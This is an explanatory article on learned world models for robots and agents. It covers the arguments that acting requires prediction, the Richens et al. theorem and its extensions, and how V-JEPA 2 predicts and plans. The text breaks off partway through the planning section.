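# World models for robots and agents: the case that acting requires prediction, the evidence and the objections

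## What is a world model, and what would a robot use one for?

A world model is a learned system that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to the actions of an agent such as a robot, a car or a game-playing program. Engineers train it on recordings, mostly video and other sensor readings, sometimes with a log of the machine's motor commands at the time. The trained model takes a description of the present and a possible action, and outputs a description of what would probably follow. Although the idea is decades old, investment has grown recently. Companies working on AI for the physical world, a wider field than world models alone, raised $7.38 billion in the first seven months of 2026, compared with $3.77 billion in all of 2025, according to CB Insights figures in *世界模型* (2026), a feature in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报).

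Many researchers argue that robots need world models to act in situations that were not in their training, but others build capable robots without them. A small kitchen task illustrates the disagreement.

### A cup, a tray and a wine glass

A robot arm on a kitchen counter must move a cup to a tray on the far side, and a wine glass stands between them.

A camera above the counter and sensors in the arm's joints supply an observation. The arm's computer responds with an action, which can be as few as seven numbers. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives an example with six numbers for the hand's position and orientation and one for the gripper. The hand moves, the scene changes slightly, the camera and sensors supply the next observation, and the loop repeats.

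Roboticists use the word "state" for the thing that changes. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li's company, defines it as a complete description of the world at one moment, down to every position, velocity and property. The arm's computer never receives that. The camera's picture does not show how heavy or slippery the cup is. If the cup has a lid, a full cup, which needs slow and level handling, can look exactly the same as an empty one, which does not. The hand also blocks the camera's view of the glass for part of the movement, and a single still image does not even show whether the cup is moving. The usual remedy is to keep a history of past observations and actions. For example, the strain on the joints when the arm lifted the cup a second ago is good evidence of its weight.

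The formal name for this arrangement is a partially observable Markov decision process. Two lines describe it:

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_t \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

The next state $s_{t+1}$ depends on the present state $s_t$, the action $a_t$, and chance. The observation $o_t$ depends on the state but reveals only part of it.

A policy is the rule or network that turns what the agent observes, and its goal, into an action. With the vertical bar read as "given", a policy and a world model look like this:

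$$\text{policy: } \; p(\text{action} \mid \text{observation}, \text{goal})$$

$$\text{world model: } \; p(\text{next state} \mid \text{current state}, \text{action})$$

A policy outputs an action, while a world model takes an action as an input. Only the policy includes the goal. A world model of the counter doesn't specify that the cup should go on the tray, so it still applies if the task changes and the cup belongs in the sink, whereas a policy trained only on trays does not. But a world model can't choose actions by itself, so another procedure has to propose them and rank the predicted results. Researchers also hope that a model trained on enough cups and glasses will work in a kitchen that wasn't in its training data. They call this zero-shot use, meaning success without any training on the particular task, object or setting.

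Working models don't have access to the true state, so they predict the next observation from a substitute, most simply the history of observations and actions. They still need the action as an input to predict what follows if the arm takes a particular action, which is called action-conditioned prediction. Without the action, the network can only predict what usually follows, which Zhu describes as an implicit average over whatever behaviour the data contain. In most home videos, for example, a hand that reaches a cup goes on to lift it, so a network trained on such clips will tend to show the cup rising whether or not the gripper has closed. Researchers are still strongly tempted to train on action-free video, meaning video with no record of the motor commands behind it, because it is abundant on the internet and robot logs are scarce.

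### Latent representations and rollouts

A camera image can hold millions of pixel values, and most of them have no bearing on the task: the grain of the counter, the reflection of a lamp. Many world models therefore do not predict images. One network, the encoder, compresses each image into a much shorter list of numbers $z_t$, the latent representation, and a second network predicts the next list from the present one and the action:

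$$p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) represented each frame of a car-racing game as 32 numbers. Training determines what each number encodes, and often no single number matches anything a person would name.

Compression reduces the computation needed for prediction, but it can discard information the robot needs. Zhu gives the extreme case of an encoder that turns every image into the same list. The model can then predict the next list with zero error, but it is useless. Even a less extreme loss would be enough to ruin the kitchen task. A wine glass is thin and transparent and takes up few pixels, so an encoder that keeps only the bulk of the picture might drop it, and then even flawless prediction would not keep the hand away from the glass. Zhu's criterion is "control sufficiency", which means that an agent working from the latent representation must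 be able to do as well as one working from the full history.

Researchers disagree about how to get there. Some systems, including the well-known Dreamer family, train the encoder together with a decoder that rebuilds the image from the short list. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks this wastes capacity on surface detail. He proposes instead the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network trained to predict the latent representation of missing or future input rather than its pixels. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) takes a position in between, arguing that rebuilding the image is a good way to find out what the compressed version has lost, even though exact pixels are not the goal. For example, an engineer could decode the list and check whether the wine glass is still on the counter.

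One prediction may cover only a fraction of a second, and moving a cup takes longer. To look further ahead, the computer feeds each prediction back into the model along with the next action. This chain of predictions is called a rollout, and errors accumulate along it. If the model places the cup two millimetres too far to the left at every step, after fifteen steps the predicted cup is three centimetres from where the real one would be, which could easily be the whole gap between the cup and the glass.

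### What the predictions are for

A model-based agent uses an explicit predictive model to choose its actions or learn how to act, while a model-free agent learns a policy directly. A model-free robot arm might learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. It receives a point when the cup lands on the tray and a penalty when the glass breaks, and it adjusts its policy after each attempt. A model-based arm can also use the breakage to correct its prediction of what happens when its hand is at that height and the glass is in that spot, and it can use the corrected prediction in other tasks. The boundary between the two is blurry. As Zhu notes, a policy learned directly may still have to capture some of the environment's dynamics implicitly to choose well.

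Given a decent model of the counter, an engineer can do four things with it.

- Planning: the computer rolls out several possible movements, compares the predicted results and picks one that brings the cup to the tray with the glass still standing.
- Training a policy inside the model, or imagination training: the policy improves by trial and error on predicted outcomes, where a broken glass costs nothing.
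- Shaping a policy's internal representations: engineers train the policy network to predict coming observations as well as actions, so that whatever it learns about cups and glasses for the prediction is also there for the choice of action.
- Simulating for tests and data: the model stands in for the kitchen, either to try out a finished policy before it goes near real glassware or to generate additional training examples.

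A robot that plans with a world model usually executes only the first action of its plan, then takes a new observation and plans again. Control engineers call this model-predictive control. It limits how much prediction error accumulates, because each new rollout starts from the latest camera image instead of an earlier prediction.

The case for shaping representations rests partly on arithmetic. A demonstration of the cup task tells the network seven numbers per step about the right action, while the next camera image contains hundreds of thousands or millions of values to predict. A robot policy that learns from both, usually one built on a video generator, goes by the name of world action model (WAM). Zhu writes its target as a joint probability and splits it into two factors, with $h_t$ for the history and $g$ for the goal:

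$$p(o_{t+1}, a_t \mid h_t, g) = p(a_t \mid h_t, g) \; p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, g)$$

The first factor on the right is a policy and the second is an action-conditioned world model, so a network that learns the left-hand side has in effect learned both. The network can also work in the other order, first predicting the next image on the way to the goal, such as the cup a little nearer the tray, and then inferring which action would lead there. This inference, called inverse dynamics, is one way to get motor commands from a model trained mostly on video without recorded actions.

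The main alternative to using a world model is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy built on a model pretrained on images and text, then trained on robot demonstrations to output actions. A VLA maps the picture of the counter and the words "put the cup on the tray" directly to motor commands, without explicitly predicting what those commands will do. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) names RT-2, OpenVLA and π0 as the pioneering VLAs.

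### One name for several things

The British psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head can try out alternatives there and react to situations before they arise. The model need not look like what it represents. Craik's example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that reproduces the rise and fall of the water but looks nothing like the sea. Researchers studying movement arrived at a related idea, the forward model, because the senses are slow. Visual signals take about 80 milliseconds to reach the parietal cortex, which is a long time in a fast reach. Tanaka, Ishikawa and colleagues (2020), in *The Cerebro-Cerebellum as a Locus of Forward Model*, review evidence that the brain compensates by predicting the results of its own motor commands. Schmidhuber (1990), in *Reinforcement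 Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, applied the idea to neural networks. One network learned to predict the next inputs of a second, including its "pain" and "pleasure" signals, and the second used those predictions to learn how to act. The same year, Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990), in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, planned with a learned model and tried the method on a robotics problem. The term "world model" returned to prominence in 2018, when Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent for a simple video game entirely inside a learned model of the game.

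Use of the phrase has since spread much faster than agreement on its meaning. In remarks quoted in O'Brien (2026), *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, LeCun calls it a buzzword and uses it for something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions." World Labs complains that people apply the same label to a video model that produces beautiful but impossible flames, a language model that improvises a playable game, and a physics engine that simulates combustion faithfully. 科技日报 sorts the field into four technical approaches, and the kitchen counter example shows how little they need to have in common.

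| Kind of system | What it puts out | Examples | What it would offer the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video generator | Images | OpenAI's Sora; Google DeepMind's Genie, now in its fourth version | A convincing clip of the move, in which the glass may change shape or vanish if the clip runs long |
| Latent dynamics model | Latent representations | Dreamer; the JEPA family | Fast, cheap rollouts that a person cannot easily inspect and that may omit small details |
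| 3D scene generator | Geometry | World Labs' Marble | A counter with consistent distances from every angle, but no complete account of how things move |
| Physics engine | Motions and forces | The engine inside Fysiverse, a system from a Shanghai start-up | Calculated motion, provided that someone has supplied the right shapes, weights and friction |

A conventional physics engine falls outside the definition at the start of this section because people write its equations and it learns nothing from data. Hybrids such as Fysiverse are harder to classify, since the engine computes what happens and a generative model then draws it. Sources also disagree about which learned systems count. World Labs counts systems that output actions, including VLAs, as a kind of world model called a planner. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) excludes a VLA unless some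 predicted future influences what it does or how it learns. Hou and colleagues exclude video generators that offer only plausible-looking output. The same robot can therefore count as evidence for world models under one definition and against them under another, so it is more useful to ask what a system predicts, from what, and with what benefit than whether it is called a world model.

### Plausible, controllable, actionable

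Wang and colleagues offer a better yardstick than the name. They set three standards for a prediction, each more demanding than the one before.

A *plausible* prediction fits what the agent has observed so far and preserves the structure that matters for the task, such as which objects there are, where they are and how they can move. It need not be an image, so a latent dynamics model can make one too. In a plausible prediction, a cup remains the same cup from one step to the next, a glass is still there after a hand passes in front of it, and a cup released by the gripper in mid-air falls. Wang and colleagues want these properties measured over time, because predicted images can be sharp even when a glass in them has drifted five centimetres.

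A *controllable* prediction also responds correctly to actions. Suppose the computer queries the model with two commands, one that swings the cup wide of the glass and one that drives it straight through. In the first prediction the glass should stand and in the second it should topple. For two action sequences $a$ and $a'$ whose real effects differ, Wang and colleagues require

$$p(z' \mid h_t, \mathrm{do}(a)) \neq p(z' \mid h_t, \mathrm{do}(a'))$$

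where $z'$ is the predicted outcome and "do" marks an action that the agent deliberately carries out. The difference must also match what happens in real trials that the model has not trained on; two clips that merely look different do not pass.

A model trained on a log of past actions may still predict the results of new actions incorrectly, because something outside the camera's view may have influenced both the action and the result. Suppose the people steering the arm during data collection carried full cups slowly and empty ones fast, and lids hid the contents. The recordings then contain many fast movements and no spills. A model trained on them will predict that fast movements are safe, but the arm will spill the first full cup it moves fast.

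A prediction is *actionable* if it improves decisions. We can test this by running the same robot arm with and without the model's predictions, keeping the controller and computing budget the same. If more cups reach the tray or fewer glasses break with the predictions, they are actionable. They don't need to be realistic images either. Wang and colleagues observe that before reaching for a cup, a person anticipates its weight and shapes the hand to suit, and that this anticipation is coarse and rarely pictorial.

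The standards build on one another in principle, but experiments do not always test them in order. A team can report that its robot drops fewer cups without checking whether the model's predictions change correctly with different commands. Wang and colleagues want researchers to state such gaps openly rather than infer the missing results from the success rate. Average accuracy can also mislead because, as Zhu points out, a model's errors matter most in the situations that the policy brings about. A model that predicts a blurry kitchen but gets the gap between cup and glass right is more useful for controlling the arm than one with the opposite strengths.

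## Why is prediction argued to be necessary for acting?

Prediction can improve a robot's decisions without being necessary, because the robot might have done just as well by other means. Some researchers argue that machines will not become generally competent in the physical world until they can predict it. Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, the best-known advocates of world models, give mostly informal arguments about goals, cost and data. In 2025 a group at Google DeepMind published a mathematical proof that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment.

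### Four informal arguments

One argument for prediction is that nobody can list in advance everything people will ask of a robot. On this argument, a model of what actions lead to does not depend on the goal, so a robot with an accurate model can take on an unfamiliar goal without further training, by searching for actions whose predicted result matches it. LeCun made this case to the Google executive James Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He said that people use a mental model to plan in situations they have never faced, whereas developers have to train a pure language model for every situation it may encounter. But the argument shows only that a good model would be enough, not that one is necessary, because a policy trained on many goals might also handle new ones.

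One argument for prediction is that real trial and error is slow and sometimes dangerous, and each attempt teaches the robot little. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) points out that a reward is a single number, so an agent that learns from rewards alone needs a great many attempts. In a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called the number of attempts "insane". An agent that can learn how the world works by watching it doesn't need most of them. LeCun's example is a car that takes a bend too fast. A reinforcement learner may need thousands of trials to discover the danger, but a person can foresee the skid from everyday experience of moving objects, and a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) adds that a learned simulator replaces slow real-world interactions, which have to happen one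 after another, with queries that take little compute and can run in parallel.

This is a good argument for practising outside the real world, but a hand-written physics engine also allows that, without a learned model. The 2026 paper responds that hand-coded simulators are brittle. A later section covers the evidence on how much experience learned models save.

Another argument for prediction is that it can use more of the available data. Video without recorded actions is abundant, while robot logs are scarce because somebody has to run a robot to produce them. A predictive model can train on this video, unlike a policy that learns by copying actions. According to this argument, a robot should therefore get most of its knowledge of the world from predicting video, and use its few recorded actions to learn how its own body's movements affect that world.

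LeCun supports this with evidence from infants, who learn in their first months that objects persist and fall, mostly by observation and before they can do much. But in the conversation with Manyika, he also describes eight-month-olds in highchairs who throw their toys to the ground again and again to see whether everything falls. Infants that age have already watched many things fall, which suggests that learning by watching has limits.

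The last argument is that text leaves out much of the physical knowledge that acting requires. Language models learned chiefly from writing, and people rarely write down how hard to grip a cup or how a room looks from behind the sofa. In an essay that O'Brien quotes, Li contrasts the statistical structure of text with that of "space and time", which a world model learns. In O'Brien's article, the roboticist Martin Hebert says that picking up a coffee mug involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand, and the physical contact with the cup. LeCun argues that much of common sense comes from interaction with the physical world and appears in no text.

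The premises are hard to dispute, but they support training on sensory data more strongly than they support prediction. They count against training on text alone, and a vision-language-action model (VLA) gets physical detail from images and robot demonstrations without having to predict what its actions will do.

### A four-year-old's data

LeCun has put a number on what vision could supply. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the estimate assumes that visual data reach the brain at about 2 megabytes a second:

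$$16{,}000 \text{ h} \times 3{,}600 \text{ s/h} \times 2\times10^{6} \text{ bytes/s} \approx 1.2\times10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

Language models read text in fragments called tokens, each three or four bytes long. The same amount of text would therefore be roughly 30 trillion tokens, about the size of the largest training sets developers have disclosed. By these figures, a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as a large language model has through text. According to Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, LeCun concludes that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

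The obvious objection is that raw bytes are not usable information. By this method of counting, a baby who stares at a ceiling for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes, almost all of which repeats the first second. Suppose a child's surroundings could be described as compactly as the car-racing game that Ha and Schmidhuber compressed to 32 numbers a frame. At ten frames a second and four bytes a number, four years of waking life would come to about $7\times10^{10}$ bytes, less than a thousandth of the original figure. This correction is surely too large, because a home has much more detail than a racing game, but nobody knows the right one. Text is repetitive too, though far less so.

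LeCun concedes part of the point in his own method. He told Manyika that a video contains too much detail for any system to predict, and that a learner should find a representation that leaves out the unpredictable part, which is the idea behind JEPA. A count made before that filtering is a poor measure of how much is left afterwards. Repetition is still useful to a learner that predicts, because it can learn that the ceiling stays where it is from one second to the next. The estimate is good evidence that vision offers plenty of data, but a count of bytes doesn't show that a child learns more from vision than a chatbot learns from text.

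### The world as its own model

In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks made the classic case against internal models. He argued that a robot does better to use the world as its own model. If the robot needs to know where a wine glass is, it can look with its camera and get the current position, while a stored description goes out of date as soon as somebody moves the glass.

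Brooks built robots in layers that each connected sensing to action. In one robot, the lowest layer steered away from nearby objects detected by sonar, another made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The robot got around without a central map or planner. Brooks also appealed to evolution, which took billions of years to produce animals that could move about and respond to their surroundings, and comparatively little time after that to produce ones that could reason. He took this as a sign that sensing and acting are the hard part.

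In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues describe Brooks as holding that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from such loops of perception and action. They concede that the success of model-free agents across many tasks has largely borne this out, although their own theorem supports the opposite conclusion.

Looking again is a very good way to correct an outdated model, and model-predictive control depends on it too. But a camera shows only the present, and some choices depend on what has not happened yet. A robot can't tell by looking at an upright glass whether a fast swing of its arm would knock it over, or whether a cup with a lid on would spill. A robot without a model could still get these cases right if it had learned from earlier accidents to slow down near glasses, and Brooks would presumably have been content with that. The question is whether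 a robot can learn enough such habits to be good at *many* goals without in effect learning a model.

### The setting of the theorem

Richens and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent cannot act well without a world model. An older result, the "good regulator theorem" of Conant and Ashby (1970), aimed at a similar conclusion, but under its definition, even a policy that takes the same action in every state can count as a model. Richens and colleagues define a world model more strictly, as an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$, with bounded error, of every transition probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

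The theorem applies to environments that have a finite number of states and at least two actions, and whose probabilities do not change over time. The agent must see the state completely and not randomise. It must also be possible to get from every state to every other. A kitchen counter meets this last condition if the glass can only topple, because the arm can stand it up again, but not if the glass can break. The theorem therefore does not cover irreversible accidents, which are among the things a robot most needs to foresee.

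A simple goal is to reach a state, or to take an action in some state, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals combine into sequences, and a goal can include alternative sequences. The depth $n$ of a goal is the length of its longest sequence. In one example from the paper, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, through a series of steps that all have to work, or find an engineer and report the fault.

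The authors do not assume that the agent is perfect. They compare it with the best possible policy for each goal $\psi$ and allow a failure rate $\delta$:

$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi)$$

If the best possible policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes this for every goal up to depth $n$, although the proof uses only a small set of them.

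### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof relies on giving the agent alternatives and observing which one it chooses. Suppose an engineer wants to find out what the agent's policy implies about the risk that a fast swing will topple the glass. The engineer sets a goal that involves ten fast swings, with the glass upright before each, and gives the agent two ways to succeed. The agent can begin by closing its gripper, in which case it succeeds if the glass topples more than $r$ times, or by opening its gripper, in which case it succeeds if the glass topples at most $r$ times. The agent can't control how often the glass topples once the swings start, so its best choice is to begin with the move that succeeds under the more likely result.

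Suppose the true chance of a topple is 0.3 per swing. The probability of more than two topples in ten swings is then 0.62, and the probability of more than three is 0.35. An optimal agent will therefore close the gripper when $r$ is 0, 1 or 2, and open it when $r$ is 3 or more. An engineer who sees the agent switch at $r = 3$ can infer, from the agent's first moves and without watching any swings, that the chance of a topple is between about 0.26 and 0.35.

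More swings give a finer estimate, and for an optimal agent the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only slightly. With $\delta = 0.1$, it can choose the worse side only when the better side has a chance of about 53% or less.

Repeating this for every combination of state, action and outcome gives a complete set of estimates. Richens and colleagues prove that each of them satisfies

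$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $n = 50$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the denominator is $49 \times 0.9 = 44.1$. An event with probability 0.5 then has a maximum error of $\sqrt{0.5/44.1}$, or about 0.11. The following values come from the same formula.

| Goal depth $n$ | Failure rate $\delta$ | Maximum error when $P = 0.5$ | Maximum error when $P = 0.01$ |
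|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.064 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.0066 |
| 500 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

A less reliable agent can need just as accurate a model if its goals are deeper. An agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible policy on goals 500 steps deep must have about as accurate a model as one that does 90% as well on goals 50 steps deep. Richens and colleagues infer that an agent with any guaranteed success on very long tasks must have learned a highly accurate model.

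The theorem's guarantee is weak for rare events. With goals 50 steps deep and a 10% failure rate, the estimate of a 0.01 probability can be off by up to 0.021, about twice the probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions without having learned the risk. If each swing has a 1% chance of toppling the glass, the glass has a 61% chance of surviving 50 swings, so an agent that treats the swing as safe makes the same choices as one that knows the true risk. Over a thousand swings, it would knock the glass over about ten times. By the formula, guaranteeing an estimate within a tenth of the true 1% risk requires goals about 22,000 steps deep.

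### Extracting a model, and agents that need none

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more capable agents. They then queried the agents with a simplified version of the procedure and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones.

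None of the agents met the theorem's main condition, because each failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and as agents became able to handle deeper goals, the average error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the same rate as in the guarantee. This is encouraging for applying the idea to real agents, which also fail completely at some things. But the test environment had only 20 states, all fully visible, so it was much simpler than a real setting such as a kitchen.

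Richens and colleagues also prove that a myopic agent, one whose goals concern only the state immediately after its action, needs no model. If its goal is to have the glass upright one step from now, it only has to know which action is most likely to achieve that, not whether the chance is 99% or 60%. They construct a myopic agent that behaves optimally and identically whatever the transition probability is, so no procedure could recover that probability from its behaviour. A robot needs the probabilities only when it has to plan several steps, because it must then compare the risks of different sequences of actions.

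### Randomness, hidden states and partial models

Two of the theorem's assumptions are false for most robots, which cannot see the whole state and often have policies that involve chance. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

Randomness in an agent's choices makes its model harder to extract. An agent that chose by coin toss whenever a goal offered two options would still succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, but its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half, and the guarantee is weaker than for agents that don't choose randomly. For 50 trials and a 10% failure rate, the maximum error in an estimated probability is about 0.12 when the true probability is 50% and 0.05 when it is 1%.

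More surprisingly, Cifuentes proves that the same guarantee holds when the agent receives only partial observations, even if every state looks exactly alike. This is partly because the either-or goals have no time limit. An agent can wander at random until it happens to take the right action in the right state, so it has to make the right first move but doesn't need to know where it is. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, and everything looked alike, an optimal agent would not need to know any of the probabilities. The result might also fail if the agent were penalized for slowness. The extension to partial observability therefore depends on a kind of goal that few people would give a robot.

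Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, approaches hidden states through memory, which is closer to a robot's actual situation. For example, a robot might handle a full cup and an empty one, both with opaque lids, and be able to tell them apart only by the effort of lifting them. If its memory is the same after lifting either cup, it must give the same answer about whether a fast swing will cause a spill, and it will be wrong about one of them. Nayebi proves that an agent with a low enough *average* failure rate on such questions must have different memories of the two histories, even if its policy is randomised. This requirement covers only distinctions that the tasks test, so a robot that never has to move a cup quickly doesn't need to remember which one is full.

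In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge the assumption that one limit on an agent's failure rate can hold for every goal. They consider agents that choose actions without randomness, using only the current state and the goal. They prove that if such an agent is imperfect, then for any failure rate below 100%, it will fail more often than that on some sufficiently deep goal. Because no fixed limit holds at every depth for these imperfect agents, the original theorem's guarantee of an arbitrarily accurate model at great depth does not apply to them.

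Lu and colleagues conclude that real agents have accurate models of some transitions and poor models of others, and they give a procedure for certifying the accurate ones. The guarantee can be tighter for transitions that pass. With $n = 50$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the maximum error for a transition with probability 0.5 is about 0.04. However, the procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent only where the tester already knows that probability. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves a compatible result, that an agent competent at a limited set of intended outcomes encodes a partial model covering the actions relevant to those outcomes.

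Partial world models seem more realistic than complete ones. A robot that carries cups all day may well need a model of how cups behave, but these proofs don't imply that it needs a model of curtains.

### What the proof leaves open

One could object that the theorem assumes much of what it is meant to prove. The either-or goals come close to being questions about which of two outcomes is likelier, so an agent that reliably gets them right almost has to contain the probabilities. Cifuentes remarks that in the partially observed case the agent only has to understand the arithmetic behind its first move. Richens and colleagues suspect that other sets of tasks would also work, but they don't identify any in their proof that are made up of ordinary chores. The theorem would not apply to a robot that is very good at moving cups to trays but very bad at betting on how many glasses will fall over.

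For agents that meet the conditions, Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". This is correct if it means that a general agent must have the information in a world model. But the theorem doesn't rule out producing such an agent by model-free *training*, because it holds for any policy that meets the conditions, however it was trained. If a VLA trained only on demonstrations met them, it would contain a world model too, although nobody had trained it to predict anything. Richens and colleagues reply that since agents must acquire the information anyway, engineers may as well pursue it directly and get the benefits of an explicit model. That could well be good advice, but it depends on which method acquires the information more efficiently, and the proof doesn't address that.

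The model does not have to be explicit either. The theorem guarantees that the probabilities can be reconstructed by querying the policy, which would take on the order of 100,000 queries for an environment with 20 states, 5 actions and goals of depth 50. The network may have no separate part that serves as the model. The theorem is therefore compatible with Brooks's main objection, which was to explicit representation. Richens and colleagues suggest that engineers could use the reconstruction for safety, by extracting a model from a capable agent and checking the agent's plans against it. They also state that they have proved the model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan, so an agent could satisfy the theorem with a vast collection of well-tuned reactions.

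The proof also doesn't cover learning from perception. It assumes a list of states is given, whereas a robot has to work out what the states are from camera images. The theorem would apply equally to an agent whose programmer entered the correct probabilities by hand and to one that learned them from video, so the arguments for learning from video need separate evidence.

Finally, the theorem is about new goals in a familiar environment, but researchers hope world models will also help robots in unfamiliar ones, such as a kitchen with a slippery counter. For that case, Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals. If two things always occur together in one kitchen,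 an agent can plan well there without knowing which causes the other. It may need to know once it moves to a kitchen where one occurs without the other.

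## How does a robot choose actions by predicting their results?

The most direct way to use a world model is to search with it for the action whose predicted result is closest to the goal. A robot that does this certainly plans with its model, because it has no learned policy to use instead, whereas Richens and colleagues could not say whether a capable agent plans with the model it contains.

Visual foresight, which Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017, chose how a robot arm should push objects by predicting future video frames. PlaNet, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in 2019, searched for actions by predicting compact latent states instead of frames, and it solved simulated control tasks from images.

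In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta, including LeCun, tested a much larger system on real robot arms. They first trained the V-JEPA 2 network on ordinary video, then added V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"), which predicts the results of a robot's actions.

### Learning from video with parts hidden

V-JEPA 2 is a JEPA, so it predicts latent representations instead of pixels. It trained on more than a million hours of video, mostly from YouTube, none of which included motor commands.

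Training divides each clip into small blocks, 16 pixels square and two frames long, and hides some of them. An encoder with up to a billion parameters turns each visible block into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, receives these lists and the positions of the hidden blocks, and estimates the lists the encoder would have produced for the hidden blocks. If a hand is reaching for a cup and the hidden blocks cover the cup, a good estimate has to capture that the hand is about to touch a cup, but it can leave out the exact reflections on the glaze.

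With $x$ for the clip with blocks missing, $y$ for the complete clip and $\Delta_y$ for the hidden positions, training minimises

$$\left\| P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}\bigl(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\bigr) \right\|_1$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor, and the bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences.

Training could bring this loss to zero by producing the useless encoder Zhu warned of, which turns every input into the same list. Researchers call this representation collapse, and Assran and colleagues use two methods to prevent it. They compute the targets with a second copy of the encoder, whose weights $\bar\theta$ are a slow-moving average of the first copy's. They also apply a "stop-gradient", written sg, so training never adjusts a target to make it easier to predict. At each training step, the targets differ from clip to clip, so a constant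 output would score badly.

This works in practice, but nobody fully understands why. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, point out that the two devices do not, in general, amount to minimising any well-defined quantity. Their own JEPA does without them and adds a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \right\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

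The first term is the prediction error. The second takes a batch of latent representations $Z$, projects them onto 1,024 random directions, and measures how far the distribution of values along each direction is from a bell curve. A collapsed encoder puts all the values at a single point, which is far from a bell curve, so the second term is large.

### Adding actions

After the first stage, V-JEPA 2 can estimate the missing parts of a video, but it has no input for actions. Assran and colleagues freeze the encoder, so that further training can't change it, and train a new predictor with 300 million parameters on top of it. Freezing it also rules out collapse at this stage, because the targets are fixed.

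The new predictor learns from under 62 hours of video, about one hour for every 16,000 used in the first stage. The video comes from Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people steer a Franka robot arm by remote control. Each four-second clip has 16 frames, and each frame is paired with the position, orientation and gripper opening of the robot's hand. Subtracting one frame's values from the next frame's gives the action as seven numbers. The predictor receives no rewards, task descriptions or labels showing which attempts succeeded.

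For each frame, the encoder outputs a 16-by-16 grid with 1,408 numbers at each position, or 360,448 in total. The image has only 196,608 colour values, so the latent representation in this case is larger than the image. Any advantage it has must come from which information it keeps and how it arranges that information.

The training loss is the sum of two terms. The first, called teacher forcing, measures predictions one step ahead. The predictor always gets the true representations of the frames so far, along with the hand's states and actions, and estimates the next representation. Averaged over the 15 transitions in a clip, this is

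$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15} \left\| \hat z_{k+1} - z_{k+1} \right\|_1$$

The second term measures a short rollout. The predictor gets only the first frame and two actions, and has to use its own estimate of the second frame to predict the third:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rollout}} = \left\| P_\phi(a_{1:2};\, s_1, z_1) - z_3 \right\|_1$$

Here $s_1$ is the hand's state in the first frame. During planning, the predictor may have to use its own imperfect outputs as inputs, and the second term gives it some training on such inputs.

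### Searching for the best action

The robot receives its goal as a photograph, for instance of the cup standing on the tray. The encoder turns the photograph into a representation $z_g$, and the computer looks for the sequence of actions whose predicted outcome is closest to it:

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \left\| P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \right\|_1$$

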